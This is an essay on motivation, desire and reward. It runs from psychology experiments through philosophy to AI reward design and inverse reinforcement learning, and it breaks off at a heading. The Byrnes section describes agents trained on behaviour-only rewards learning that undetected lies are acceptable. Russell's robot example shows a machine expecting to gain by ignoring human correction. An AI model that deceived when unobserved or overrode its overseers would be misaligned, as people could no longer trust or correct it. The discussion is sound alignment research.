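In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the results of 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. They found harm mainly when people expected a tangible reward just for doing a task, however well they did it. In 1999, Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan responded with an analysis of 128 experiments. They reported errors in Cameron and Pierce's calculations and found that tangible rewards undermined intrinsic motivation whether people earned them by doing a task, finishing it or doing it well.

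Part of the disagreement was about boring tasks. Cameron and Pierce averaged the results for boring and interesting tasks together, whereas Deci and colleagues excluded boring tasks because people have no intrinsic motivation to do them. Excluding them is right for testing the theory, but a teacher whose pupils find long division boring needs the results for both kinds of task.

The argument was heated. Deci, Ryan and Koestner wrote in *The undermining effect is a reality after all* (1999) that their critics had withdrawn or failed to defend many of their own claims. Twenty years later, Ryan and colleagues wrote that nobody had seriously challenged the 1999 analysis, but Cameron and others had published a rival one in 2001, which found that rewards for good performance either raised intrinsic motivation or left it unchanged.

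In *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, Lehtivuori (2023) re-examined the question using 142 randomised laboratory experiments. The table shows how rewards affected how much people chose to do a task after the rewards ended. The unit, d, is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

| Type of reward | Effect on free choice (d) |
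|---|---|
| For doing the task | −0.42 |
| For finishing the task | −0.48 |
| For doing it well | −0.24 |
| Unexpected | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Not tied to the task | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Positive feedback | 0.33 |

At d = −0.42, about two-thirds of unrewarded people do more of the task than the average rewarded person. The effect is real but moderate, and it may be somewhat smaller than this estimate because Lehtivuori included only published articles and journals tend to prefer striking results.

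The effect on reported interest was less clear. Rewards for doing a task slightly lowered the interest people reported (−0.16), and rewards for doing it well slightly raised it (0.11). In 42 samples of employees, Lehtivuori found no reliable link between performance pay and intrinsic motivation. People often did less of a task without reporting that they liked it less, which is a problem for anyone who uses time spent on a puzzle to measure how much someone likes it.

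Tiredness might explain some of the gap. Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky reported in 2017 that people did less of a task immediately after payment ended but soon returned to their original level or above it. They concluded that people who had worked hard for money wanted a break. An eight-minute free period straight after a reward would fall within that break. Tiredness cannot explain the behaviour of Lepper's nursery children, who had at least a week to recover from six minutes of drawing.

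### The three needs of self-determination theory

Deci and Ryan built self-determination theory on these experiments. According to the theory, all people have three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the sense of being the source of one's own actions, or of acting in line with one's own values. Competence is the sense of being effective and having chances to develop one's abilities. Relatedness is the sense of caring for others and having them care in return. Ryan and colleagues regard these needs as psychological equivalents of food and water, and hold that people function badly when they aren't met.

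On this account, a reward can affect a person in two ways. If she experiences it as controlling, she starts to see herself as working for the reward, and her sense of autonomy weakens. If she experiences it as information about how well she is doing, it supports her sense of competence. A dollar per puzzle mostly has the first effect, and sincere praise mostly has the second. In 1972, Deci tested a further consequence by paying people just for turning up. Like his earlier students, they spent an afternoon on puzzles in a laboratory, but their pay did not depend on the puzzles and did not reduce their interest in them.

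The theory also applies to helping, which seems more important than solving puzzles. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2008 that toddlers of about 20 months nearly always tried to help an adult who had dropped something. Some then received a toy cube each time they helped, some received praise, and some got no response. Later, the children who had received cubes helped less often than the others. This counts against the view that people help only for what they get out of it, at least if that means things like toys.

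The three needs organise the laboratory results well, especially the difference between expected and unexpected rewards, but this does not establish that there are exactly three needs or that they are universal. A sense of control is also not the only possible explanation for the results. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argued in 2003 that an offer of payment can suggest to people that a task is unpleasant, since adults don't usually pay children to eat ice cream. A child who reached this conclusion would draw less even if she did not care about autonomy.

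### Writing curiosity as a reward

All these experiments concern rewards in the sense of prizes and payments. They refute the view that prizes simply add to whatever else people get from an activity. They leave open whether drawing for fun involves a reward signal in the brain, and one experiment suggests that it does. In 2010, Kou Murayama and colleagues scanned people's brains while they played a game of stopping a stopwatch at the right moment. Success activated the striatum and midbrain, which belong to the brain's reward system, even in people who did not expect money. After the payments stopped, people who had been paid for each success showed a weaker response in these regions than people who had not, and they also chose to play less in their free time.

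If the undermining effect shows up in the reward signal itself, it is little threat to the learning claim, but defenders of the claim still need to explain why the signal falls so low. The single estimate in the puzzle example would not fall below 3, so the brain must do more than keep one such estimate. For instance, it might compare the unpaid game with the earlier paid one, or respond to what the player now thinks the game is for.

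Engineers have copied intrinsic motivation in artificial agents. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the idea of internal incentives for exploration to Deci's work and the research that followed it. An agent that gets points only for finding a distant treasure may wander for a long time without learning anything, so programmers add a second reward that the agent calculates itself. Singh and colleagues' experiments with box-opening agents suggest why evolution might also have added such a reward.

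Programmers have tried several such rewards. One is entropy, which measures how widely and evenly an agent spreads its time over different situations. Another is information gain, the amount that an observation teaches the agent about how the world works. A third is empowerment, the extent to which the agent's choice of action controls what happens next. A child with a toy that has four buttons can illustrate the difference:

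| What the buttons do | Entropy of the sounds | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four play the same note | None | Ends once she has tried them | None |
| Each press plays one of four notes at random | High for as long as she plays | Ends once she sees that it is random | None |
| Each button plays its own note | High if she uses them all | Ends once she has learned them | High for as long as the toy works |

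Empowerment on the third toy is 2 bits, because her choice determines which of four sounds she gets, and two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. On the random toy it is zero, because what she presses makes no difference. Some early curious agents rewarded themselves for whatever they could not predict, so they could become fixated on a source of noise, like the random toy or a screen full of static.

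### Adults, children and programs in one game

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with intrinsically motivated AI agents in Crafter, a simple game resembling Minecraft. Players gather wood and stone, make tools, find food and fight monsters. The study analysed 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over, who played for up to 20 minutes. A video explained the controls, but nobody gave the participants a goal and the screen showed no score.

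Lidayan and colleagues trained three kinds of agent, with 13 copies of each, for a million steps. Two kinds received curiosity rewards, one based on entropy and the other on information gain. The third received ordinary game rewards for staying healthy and for each new achievement, such as making a pickaxe. Adults explored better than both kinds of curious agent on every measure. The agent with game rewards matched the adults' average number of achievements per game, but the agents needed more than a hundred times as much play as people to reach similar scores.

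Lidayan and colleagues then calculated each player's entropy, information gain and empowerment. They estimated information gain from how often a player had already tried an action in a given situation, with the first attempt counting for 0.69, the second for 0.41 and the tenth for about 0.10. Players who scored higher on achievements also had higher entropy and empowerment, but not reliably higher information gain, perhaps because someone can gain plenty of information by trying every useless action in every place. Children gained as much information as adults, although the adults got further in the game. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so Lidayan and colleagues suggest that an agent should seek variety first and control later.

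The players may have gained empowerment without pursuing it, because progress in the game raises both entropy and empowerment almost automatically. When a player makes a pickaxe, she has a new object in her inventory, which the study counts as a new situation, and she can affect more of the world. Among the agents, too, what they were rewarded for did not always match what they achieved. Those with game rewards had no curiosity reward, yet achieved about as much entropy and empowerment as those rewarded for information gain. The agents rewarded for entropy had less of it than the other trained agents. No agent was rewarded for empowerment, so the study did not test its value as a reward.

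Better evidence that people seek empowerment comes from Little Alchemy, a game in which players combine elements such as water and earth to make new ones. Franziska Brändle and colleagues found in 2023 that players preferred combinations likely to make many further ones possible. Players choose a combination before they see its result, so this preference is harder to explain as a by-product of success.

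Lidayan and colleagues also recorded what players said to themselves. Among ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often stated goals, such as "I need meat!", achieved much more (a correlation of 0.8). Asking questions made no difference. Ten children are very few, and good players may simply have more goals to talk about. But if the result holds up, a reward for novelty or control would only partly explain how children explore, because they also set themselves specific goals.

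### Whether a need explains more than a reward

Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, think that psychologists too often name a need without explaining it. For example, psychologists usually say that people explore, practise and ask for feedback because they have a need for competence. But nobody says what this need consists of or how it produces the behaviour. Hunger has known causes in the body, so comparing the need for competence to hunger makes it seem better understood than it is.

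Some researchers explain curiosity as a series of steps. A person notices a gap in her knowledge, estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it, and looks for the answer if the estimate is high enough. Finding the answer is rewarding, so she becomes more likely to look for similar information again. What she learns also makes her aware of new gaps, so the process can sustain itself for years. Someone who reads about the Roman army, for example, may start to wonder how the soldiers were paid. A robot built this way would seem to have a need for competence, although no part of its program represents one.

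This model separates two things that the term "need for competence" combines. The reward of an answer explains why someone starts to explore, and the growing supply of questions explains why she is still interested ten years later. Bardach and Murayama, in *The role of rewards in motivation*, use the model to reconcile the two sides of the dispute over prizes. A gold star may get a bored pupil to start reading, but once reading has become rewarding in itself, more gold stars may interfere with that. This account is plausible and fits the difference between boring and interesting tasks, but they say it needs much more research.

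Murayama and Jach concede that their account still contains something like a motive, because it assumes that people seek information they expect to be rewarding. It also doesn't specify which information that is. "Intrinsic reward" can therefore be as much of a black box as "need", and anyone who adds a new intrinsic reward for each new behaviour must again choose between a false theory and an empty one. Information gain and empowerment have the advantage that researchers can calculate them before seeing what a person does.

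Murayama and Jach work through competence in detail, but autonomy is harder for those who explain motivation through reward. Deci used the idea of autonomy to predict that money and praise would have different effects, which he could not have predicted just from the claim that drawing is intrinsically rewarding. His prediction came from the more specific idea that people lose interest when they come to see a payment as their reason for acting, and calling autonomy a need added nothing to it. Even this idea can become too flexible if researchers decide after seeing the results which rewards were controlling. Lehtivuori found a weak negative correlation (−0.10) between performance pay and intrinsic motivation among employees who saw the pay as more controlling than informative, but people who already dislike their jobs may be quicker to see a bonus that way.

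Empowerment does not explain why Lepper's nursery children later lost interest in drawing, although it seems a natural way to write autonomy as a reward. A child who has heard about the certificate can still draw whatever she likes, or stop. She has as much control over what happens as before, so her empowerment has not fallen, but her reason for drawing has changed. Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) accordingly stress people's capacity for awareness and self-regulation. A programmer could still write a reward function that penalises drawing for the sake of a prize. But a child drawing for a certificate and a child drawing for fun may make exactly the same marks on the paper, so the penalty would have to depend on how the child understands her own motives.

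## Endorsing, rejecting and justifying one's own desires

The most fundamental objection to the reward model is that judging a desire, and acting on reasons, cannot be reduced to being moved by reward. People often judge their own motives. A child who notices that she is drawing only to win a certificate may wish that she still drew for fun. Adults are ashamed of envy, proud of patience and annoyed at how much they want a cigarette.

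### The unwilling addict

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described three drug addicts who all take the drug but differ in what they think of their craving.

| Addict | Craves the drug | Also wants to abstain | Which desire he wants to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | Yes | Yes | The desire to abstain |
| Wanton | Yes | Yes | He does not care |
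| Willing | Yes | Perhaps a little | The craving |

The willing addict would try to restore his craving if it faded, while the unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it. The unwilling addict can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moves him (quoted in Pomona College's notes on the paper).

A second-order desire is a desire about another desire. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition if the person wants that other desire to move him to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave heroin for a day to understand her patients, without wanting to take any. She has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Frankfurt thought that a being without second-order volitions is not a person.

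A list of value estimates leaves out whether a person endorses or rejects a desire. If the three addicts each estimate the value of taking the drug at 8 and of abstaining at 5, they all take it, and the numbers don't show which of them is horrified by doing so.

A defender can answer that a planning agent may have second-order desires too. Suppose a woman habitually takes the drug, but she calculates that a life without it would be worth 9 and a life with it 2. If her model of the world includes her own craving, she can foresee that it will lead her to the worse life. She then finds it attractive to weaken the craving, for example by asking her sister to look after her money.

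This works for desires that get in the way of something else. In December 2025, however, Steven Byrnes pointed out that the same kind of reasoning usually favors keeping a desire, because an agent that wants X is more likely to get it. His example is an agent whose utility is log(x) + log(y), with ten hours to divide between x and y. It does best by spending five hours on each, which scores about 3.2. If it stopped caring about y and spent nine hours on x and one on y, the result would score only 2.2 by its present standard. The agent is torn between x and y, but it doesn't want to be rid of either desire. People do regard some of their desires, even harmless ones, as foreign to them, so he thinks their second-order desires need another source.

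Frankfurt's own theory is also open to the objection, made by Watson (1982) in his introduction to the anthology *Free Will*, that higher-order desires are simply more desires. If having a craving is not enough to make it what the addict really wants, it is unclear why having a wish to be free of it would be enough. The state in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* conditions citizens from birth to like their place in society, and their second-order volitions might match their desires perfectly.

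### Wanting something without valuing it

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, had already proposed a different account. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. According to Watson, the player wants to do this but does not value it at all. In the other example, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby.

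An economist or an AI researcher might say that the squash player holds back because hitting his opponent would bring a satisfaction of +3 and consequences worth −50. Watson rejects the +3, because the player sees nothing good about the blow for the consequences to outweigh.

Watson explains the difference by contrasting David Hume with Plato. In Hume's view, reason works out what is true and how to get what one wants, but does not determine what to want. Plato thought reason was itself a source of motivation, because to judge something good is already to want it. The reward-function model of motivation matches Hume's view, since the reward function supplies the starting values and planning only works out how to achieve them. Watson follows Plato in holding that a person's judgement can set starting values of its own.

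He thinks values and desires can have the same object. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry or because she thinks she should be well nourished, and these desires differ only in their source. He also accepts that people would not value some activities, such as sex, if they had no appetite for them. Even an unwelcome desire gives a person some reason to act, since frustration is unpleasant. But this is a reason to get rid of the desire, and a cold shower could remove an unwelcome sexual desire just as well as satisfying it would.

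A reward model therefore needs two quantities to represent Watson's squash player, one for how strongly an action attracts him and one for how good he thinks it is. That is not a large change, since the brain already seems to separate wanting from liking. It is harder to explain where his judgment of how good an action is comes from, if not from reward.

Watson's account also seems to give judgement too much weight. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to hand over his friend Jim, a man escaping from slavery, but finds that he can't. If Huck's values are whatever he judges best, then his loyalty to Jim is a desire that overrode them. Yet most readers think his loyalty is the best thing about him. Watson conceded in 1987 that equating what people value with what they judge good was too rationalistic. Huck's case helps defenders of the reward model because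 it suggests that what someone cares about can lie in his motives even when his stated reasons oppose them.

### Strong evaluation and commitment

In essays published in 1976 and 1977, Charles Taylor distinguished two kinds of judgement people make when they reject a desire. A hungry man might put off lunch because the pool is about to close and he wants to swim first. If the pool stayed open, he would have no reason to wait. Taylor calls this weak evaluation. A soldier might resist the desire to run away because running would be cowardly, and he would still have that reason even if running away didn't keep him from anything else he wanted. Taylor calls this strong evaluation. Such judgements classify desires as noble or base, generous or petty, and they concern what sort of person one is.

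A reward function can assign a large negative number to running away, but Taylor would say that the number omits the soldier's reason. The soldier could also come to think that he had misunderstood courage, and that refusing a pointless order would be braver. His desires would then change because he described his situation differently, even though he had received no new reward or punishment. A model-based learner can change its plans when its beliefs change, as rats do with spoiled pellets. To model the soldier, its reward or value estimates would also have to depend on its understanding of concepts such as courage.

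In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen criticized economists for describing each person by a single ranking of outcomes. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes someone feel sick and she acts to stop it, her motive is sympathy, and stopping it makes her feel better. If hearing about torture does not make her feel worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is prepared to act against it, her motive is commitment. Commitment can lead a person to choose something she expects to be worse for her than an available alternative.

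Sen illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed and says he would have taken the small one. "Then what are you complaining about?" the second might reply, since the first boy has the small apple. If the first boy's politeness came from sympathy, he should be content, because his friend is enjoying the large apple. His annoyance makes sense if he would have taken the small apple out of commitment to a rule of good manners that his friend has just broken.

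According to Sen, one ranking cannot represent all of what a person will choose, what would be good for her and what she thinks she ought to do. He suggests adding a ranking of rankings. A smoker, for example, may prefer smoking but think it would be better to prefer not smoking.

A committed person's goals might still meet the conditions of Bowling and colleagues' theorem, so Sen's argument doesn't refute it. But the argument does count against reading the resulting numbers as her welfare or pleasure. A defender may answer that committed people get a reward signal from doing the right thing, and there is some evidence for this. In 2007, William Harbaugh and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 women while money went from their accounts to a food bank. Reward areas responded even when the transfer was compulsory, and more strongly when it was voluntary. This shows that giving can be rewarding,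 but it doesn't show that people give in order to be rewarded.

### Desires as representations of reward

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) replies to all four philosophers, starting from neuroscience. Desires normally move people to act, bring pleasure when satisfied, and determine what counts as a reward in learning. Most philosophers regard the first of these features as essential, but Schroeder chooses the third. On his theory, a father wants his daughter to be safe if his brain uses its representation of her safety to produce a reward signal. The desire usually leads to action and pleasure, but a paralysed or deeply depressed father could still have it.

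On this theory the father wants his daughter's safety, not a reward signal. Schroeder therefore avoids the claim that people want reward, although he defines desire in terms of it. In *In Praise of Desire* (2014), he and Arpaly also answer the case of the unwilling addict. They argue that addictive drugs interfere directly with the reward system, so the brain learns as if the drugs had satisfied a much stronger desire than the addict has. The resulting urge is out of proportion to what he cares about, so he can rightly complain that it misrepresents him, even if he has no second-order desire.

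This explains the effects of drugs well, but the squash player less well, since no chemical has distorted his reward system. If he would find the blow satisfying, Schroeder has to say that he desires it, and that his horror comes from stronger desires, such as the desire not to hurt people. This brings back the +3 that Watson rejected. Schroeder could accept this and deny that the player's opinion of his own urge settles what he wants. The theory also depends on how the brain produces reward signals from complex thoughts such as "my daughter is safe", a problem Byrnes has tried to solve for social desires.

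### How Approval Reward is supposed to work

Byrnes thinks people judge their own desires mainly because of an inborn drive he calls Approval Reward. It gives a person a positive signal when someone important to her seems pleased with her, and a negative one when that person seems displeased. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposes a multi-step mechanism for this drive.

First, an inborn detector in the brainstem responds to a face, a voice or eye contact. The brain then briefly stops attending to the person's own bodily feelings. Circuits that have learned to predict her feelings from her thoughts keep running, but she is now thinking about somebody else, say Zoe, so they predict how Zoe seems to feel. The steering subsystem, which produces inborn rewards, cannot interpret what Zoe is talking about, but it can use the signal that Zoe seems pleased.

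The reward also depends on whether the brain classes Zoe as a friend or an enemy and on how important the encounter feels, which Byrnes links to a quick rise in bodily arousal. His diagram amounts roughly to this:

reward = friend or enemy (+1 or −1) × importance × how pleased the other person seems

Some invented numbers show how it works:

| Other person | Friend or enemy | Importance | Apparent feeling | Reward |
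|---|---|---|---|---|
| An admired teacher, delighted | +1 | 3 | +2 | +6 |
| The same teacher, disappointed | +1 | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| A neighbour, delighted | +1 | 0.5 | +2 | +1 |
| A hated rival, delighted | −1 | 2 | +2 | −4 |

The formula doesn't require the other person to be pleased with *her*. According to Byrnes, she learns to want other people's good opinion because the circuit responds most strongly to eye contact and to being spoken to, and people who do these things are usually thinking about her. When the other person's feelings have nothing to do with her, the same circuit produces what he calls Sympathy Reward, which leads to compassion.

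Finally, the brain generalises from real encounters to imagined ones. Just picturing the teacher's reaction brings a weak version of the reward, which Byrnes equates with pride. He suspects that most people briefly imagine how others see them thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing.

He explains second-order desires by distinguishing the appeal of doing something from the appeal of being someone who does it. Suppose a man enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone. The thought of a book appeals to him directly, but the thought of himself as a reader also involves how he looks to others, so its appeal depends on the people he admires. If they love the outdoors and laugh at bookworms, he will think of walking as what he really wants and of reading as a bad habit. If they are scholars, he will probably think the reverse. Similarly, an unwilling addict finds the thought of heroin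 attractive but the thought of being a heroin addict awful.

On this account, urges and values do come from different sources, as Watson said, but both sources are parts of the reward function. Byrnes says "mostly" since people can also reject a desire because it stops them from getting something else.

### Why the reward has to depend on thoughts

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist", after the school of psychology, if it depends only on an agent's visible actions or the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in AI research are behaviorist. Approval Reward is not behaviorist, because it also depends on what the agent is thinking.

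The difference matters for a value such as honesty. A trainer can penalise only the lies he detects, so his penalties also teach the agent that undetected lies are fine.

| What the agent does | Penalty from a trainer who watches behaviour | Penalty from Approval Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lies and gets caught | Yes | Yes |
| Lies and gets away with it | No | Yes, if it imagines an admired person's reaction |
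| Considers lying, then tells the truth | No | Yes, while it considers lying |

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who admires Hugh. Hugh prizes honesty, and Alex would love Hugh to think him honest. Alex could probably trick Hugh into believing it, but as soon as he considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the idea becomes unpleasant. If Alex cared only about Hugh's eventual opinion, a trick that was certain to work would be as good as real honesty.

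Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain long-term plans. An 18-year-old who hopes to be a doctor in 15 years signs up for a chemistry class. With a discount rate of 0.99 per day, a reward 15 years away would keep only about one part in 10²⁴ of its weight. She has also never been a doctor, so she cannot have learned from experience how rewarding it is. Byrnes concludes that something must make the class attractive now, almost always the approval she gets, or imagines getting, for being on her way to a medical career. Similarly, Byrnes thinks that someone who does without things today to buy a car in three months already feels good about saving, because she is proud of it and has probably told her friends.

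Byrnes is right that a distant goal needs some present pull, but it need not come from approval. Someone planning to buy a car can find it exciting to imagine driving it, even if nobody else would be impressed. A woman who secretly saves money for months so that she can leave a violent husband may also be afraid rather than proud. Byrnes could reply that she imagines a friend cheering her on, but relief at the thought of being safe is a simpler explanation. Pride probably does help many people save. A study could test how much, for example by comparing people who tell their friends about a savings plan with people who agree to keep it secret.

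### People who defy everyone they admire

If self-judgement comes from other people's approval, it is hard to explain why some people act on principle when everyone they respect condemns them. The Nazis beheaded Franz Jägerstätter, an Austrian farmer and devout Catholic, in August 1943 for refusing to fight for Hitler. His neighbours, his priest and the bishop of Linz had all urged him to serve, and he knew that refusing would leave his wife a widow and their daughters fatherless.

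In a comment on his own essay about Alex and Hugh, Byrnes accepts that people sometimes act on their self-image even when they are confident that those they care about most will despise them for it. He explains that the admirer does not have to be present, alive or even real. Someone can be moved by how he would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Approval over a lifetime has shaped his self-image, but he is no longer seeking anyone's actual approval. This fits Jägerstätter quite well. He wanted to be faithful to Christ, and in prison it comforted him greatly to learn that a priest, Franz Reinisch, had died for the same refusal a year earlier.

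But the bishop also admired Christ. The two men differed over what Christ would approve of, and Jägerstätter reached his answer by thinking about whether the war was just. He concluded that military service was wrong, and so he imagined that Christ would condemn it. Approval Reward may explain why this conclusion motivated him so strongly, but not how he reached it.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes a second route to pride that starts with a desire rather than a person. Someone may become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, but he may also start by loving wine, come to admire others who love it, and then feel proud of being like them. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty in this second way. He has always hated being confused and loved working things out, so he admires people who make things clear.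 When he is tempted to lie, he says, he pictures himself getting caught. Yet he worries about this even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he is protecting his self-image rather than his reputation.

This second route makes defiance easier to understand but reduces the role of approval, because the love of wine or clarity comes first and determines whose approval the person wants. The theory may also fit every case. If the admirer can be anyone, living or imaginary, nearly any act of conscience has a possible admirer behind it. But Byrnes makes one prediction that could turn out false, which is that people in whom the circuit is weak, including one type of sociopath, should take little pride in following norms.

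Autism is a harder test, since Byrnes thinks many autistic people have an especially weak drive to be liked. In 2011, Keise Izuma and colleagues found that non-autistic people gave more to charity when somebody was watching, while autistic people gave about as much either way. The study was small, but it suggests that someone can be generous without much concern for reputation. Byrnes could attribute the generosity to Sympathy Reward, which he thinks is closer to normal in autistic people.

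AI researchers have a practical reason to care how pride develops. Byrnes suspects that an AI system that learned to seek one person's approval would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. He therefore prefers the route that starts from a desire, such as a dislike of confusion, but says he has no complete plan for building it.

### Evidence for the circuit

Nobody has found the proposed circuit. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says he is less confident in the later steps than in the earlier ones, and he calls the specific social circuits "oversimplified at best". He does not know which cells would register that someone is a friend, but guesses that they are somewhere in the middle of the hypothalamus. He still describes the theory as a sketch in the preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which he revised in May 2026.

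Byrnes suggests that researchers could look for it by finding the brainstem cells that detect faces, tracing which cells they connect to and studying these one at a time. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would also help. Some existing experiments are consistent with the theory. For instance, rats will free a trapped rat if they are friendly towards it. But he points out that a simpler mechanism, such as an inborn liking for another rat's happy squeaks, could explain results like this.

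There is better evidence for the general idea that approval is rewarding. In 2008, Izuma and colleagues reported that learning of a stranger's good opinion activated some of the same parts of the striatum as winning money. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have spread norms since early in human history by acting as reinforcement and punishment. Neither the brain scans nor this argument requires Byrnes's particular circuit.

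Other researchers explain obedience to norms differently. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a dedicated "norm system", a set of mental mechanisms for learning local rules, following them and punishing people who break them. If this system exists, people may follow a rule because they have absorbed it, without imagining anyone's reaction. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes the common view that people inherit such specialised mechanisms genetically, and proposes that culture plays a much larger part in building them. If people who care little about approval still follow pointless local rules in private, that would favour a norm system over Approval Reward.

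### Explaining a value and justifying it

Even if Byrnes's theory is correct in every detail, a woman who learned that she values honesty because of a teacher she admired could still ask whether honesty is worth having.

Two children might learn arithmetic for gold stars. The first child's teacher gives a star for each correct answer, and the child comes to believe that 7 × 8 is 56. The second child's teacher gives stars for whatever answer the teacher likes, and the child comes to believe that it is 54. Reward explains both beliefs, though only the first is true, so a person who wants to know whether a history of reward should worry her has to ask what the reward depended on.

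The same question can undermine a value. A man who despises a regional accent may remember that he started when his classmates laughed at a boy who had it. Their laughter had nothing to do with whether people with that accent deserve contempt, so he has good reason to doubt his attitude. His dislike of cruelty also has a history, but that alone does not give him the same reason to doubt it.

Reward also does not justify a value. If a man's brain rewards him for humiliating rivals, that may explain why he does it, but it does not excuse him, and he would not offer it as an excuse. Someone deciding whether to keep a promise has to think about the promise. She could use information about her dopamine neurons to predict how tempted she will be to break it, but not to decide whether she should.

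### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street argued in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) that there is no independent way to check values, as there is with answers in arithmetic. She was arguing against realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. She assumes that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, almost everyone thinks they have more reason to help their own children than to help strangers, and it is easy to see why selection would favour people who think so. She then asks realists how selection is related to the independent truths about value that they believe in.

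If there is no relation, selection has pushed people's judgements in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course, in which case the boat would arrive only by an extraordinary coincidence.

If our evolved values are related to independent truths about value, the obvious explanation is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise those truths. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis and that there is a better one. Parents who felt they had a reason to feed their children fed them, and the children survived. This would have happened whether or not the feeling matched an independent truth, so the truth adds nothing to the explanation.

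In her view, careful reflection does not easily resolve the dilemma, because people test each value against other values that selection has also influenced. The dilemma also applies to learning during life. If Approval Reward leads people to value what their friends and heroes approve of, a realist has to explain why that approval should track independent truths.

One realist answer, from a 2010 paper by David Enoch, assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed people towards judgements that help them survive, so if survival is good, those judgements will tend to be roughly correct, even though the truth never caused them. The usual objection is that this begs the question, because the belief that survival is good is one of the beliefs under suspicion. Creatures that had evolved to value cruelty could use the same argument to claim that their judgements were reliable.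 Enoch can reply that people cannot check their eyesight without relying on their senses either. But a scientific account of vision explains how a tree causes someone to see a tree, whereas his account includes no such link between goodness and the belief in it.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that evolution explains why people favour their families, but not why some conclude that a stranger's suffering matters as much as their own. They attributed that conclusion to reason, which evolved because it was useful in other ways but can also discover truths that gave no evolutionary advantage, as it does in advanced mathematics. If they are right, evolutionary explanations would undermine many other values but not impartial concern. However, compassion that evolved for friends could also spread to strangers, and people could learn impartial concern from a community that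 admires it.

Another answer identifies goodness with something that selection or learning could plausibly track. David Copp holds that the true moral code is the one that would best enable a society to meet its needs. Groups that cooperated well would then have tended towards roughly correct moral beliefs. Street replies that people have to decide which natural facts are morally important, and that they use their evolved values to do so.

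This reply may succeed against Copp, but Street's dilemma does not show that nothing is valuable. She concludes that what is valuable for a person depends on what follows from that person's own values, so selection and reward cannot have led people away from a truth independent of their values. People can still be wrong on this view, because their values may conflict or rest on false beliefs. The man who despises an accent is probably wrong by his own standards of fairness. Street does give up the claim that everyone must have some reason to be decent. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who valued torturing people above everything else and had made no mistake about the facts, would have most reason to torture them.

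## Inferring a person's reward function from behaviour

If what is valuable for a person depends on her own values, as Street holds, anyone who wants to help her has to find out what she values. Some AI researchers want machines to learn this by watching her. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and produces behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning "flips the problem", as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* puts it, by starting from behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it.

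Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) presented early methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell had two motives. One was to model how people and animals learn. A biologist studying a bee, for example, has to work out from its flights how it weighs nectar against distance, wind and predators. The other was to build machines for tasks that nobody knows how to score. Most adults can drive, for instance, but few could write a formula for good driving.

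A machine that only copies the driver is of little use when conditions change. In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues taught simulated four-legged robots to walk from examples, then disabled two of the legs. A robot trained to imitate failed completely, while one that had inferred a reward learned to crawl. The largest published application of reward inference that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

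### Russell's proposal

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed building AI systems whose only aim would be to satisfy human preferences. The systems would start out uncertain about what those preferences were, and human behaviour would be their ultimate source of information about them.

Russell wants the machine to be unsure mainly because an unsure machine has an incentive to accept correction. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a pile of old letters. It assigns a 60% chance to pleasing the owner (+10) and a 40% chance to upsetting her (−10).

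| What the robot does | Expected worth |
|---|---|
| Throws them out without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Leaves them alone | 0 |
| Asks, and does what she says | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

Asking is best in the table, where the owner always gives the right answer. If she gives the wrong one with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e. If the robot thinks she is wrong more than 40% of the time, it expects to serve her better by ignoring her. So the proposal's safety depends on how the robot models human error.

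### The noisily rational person

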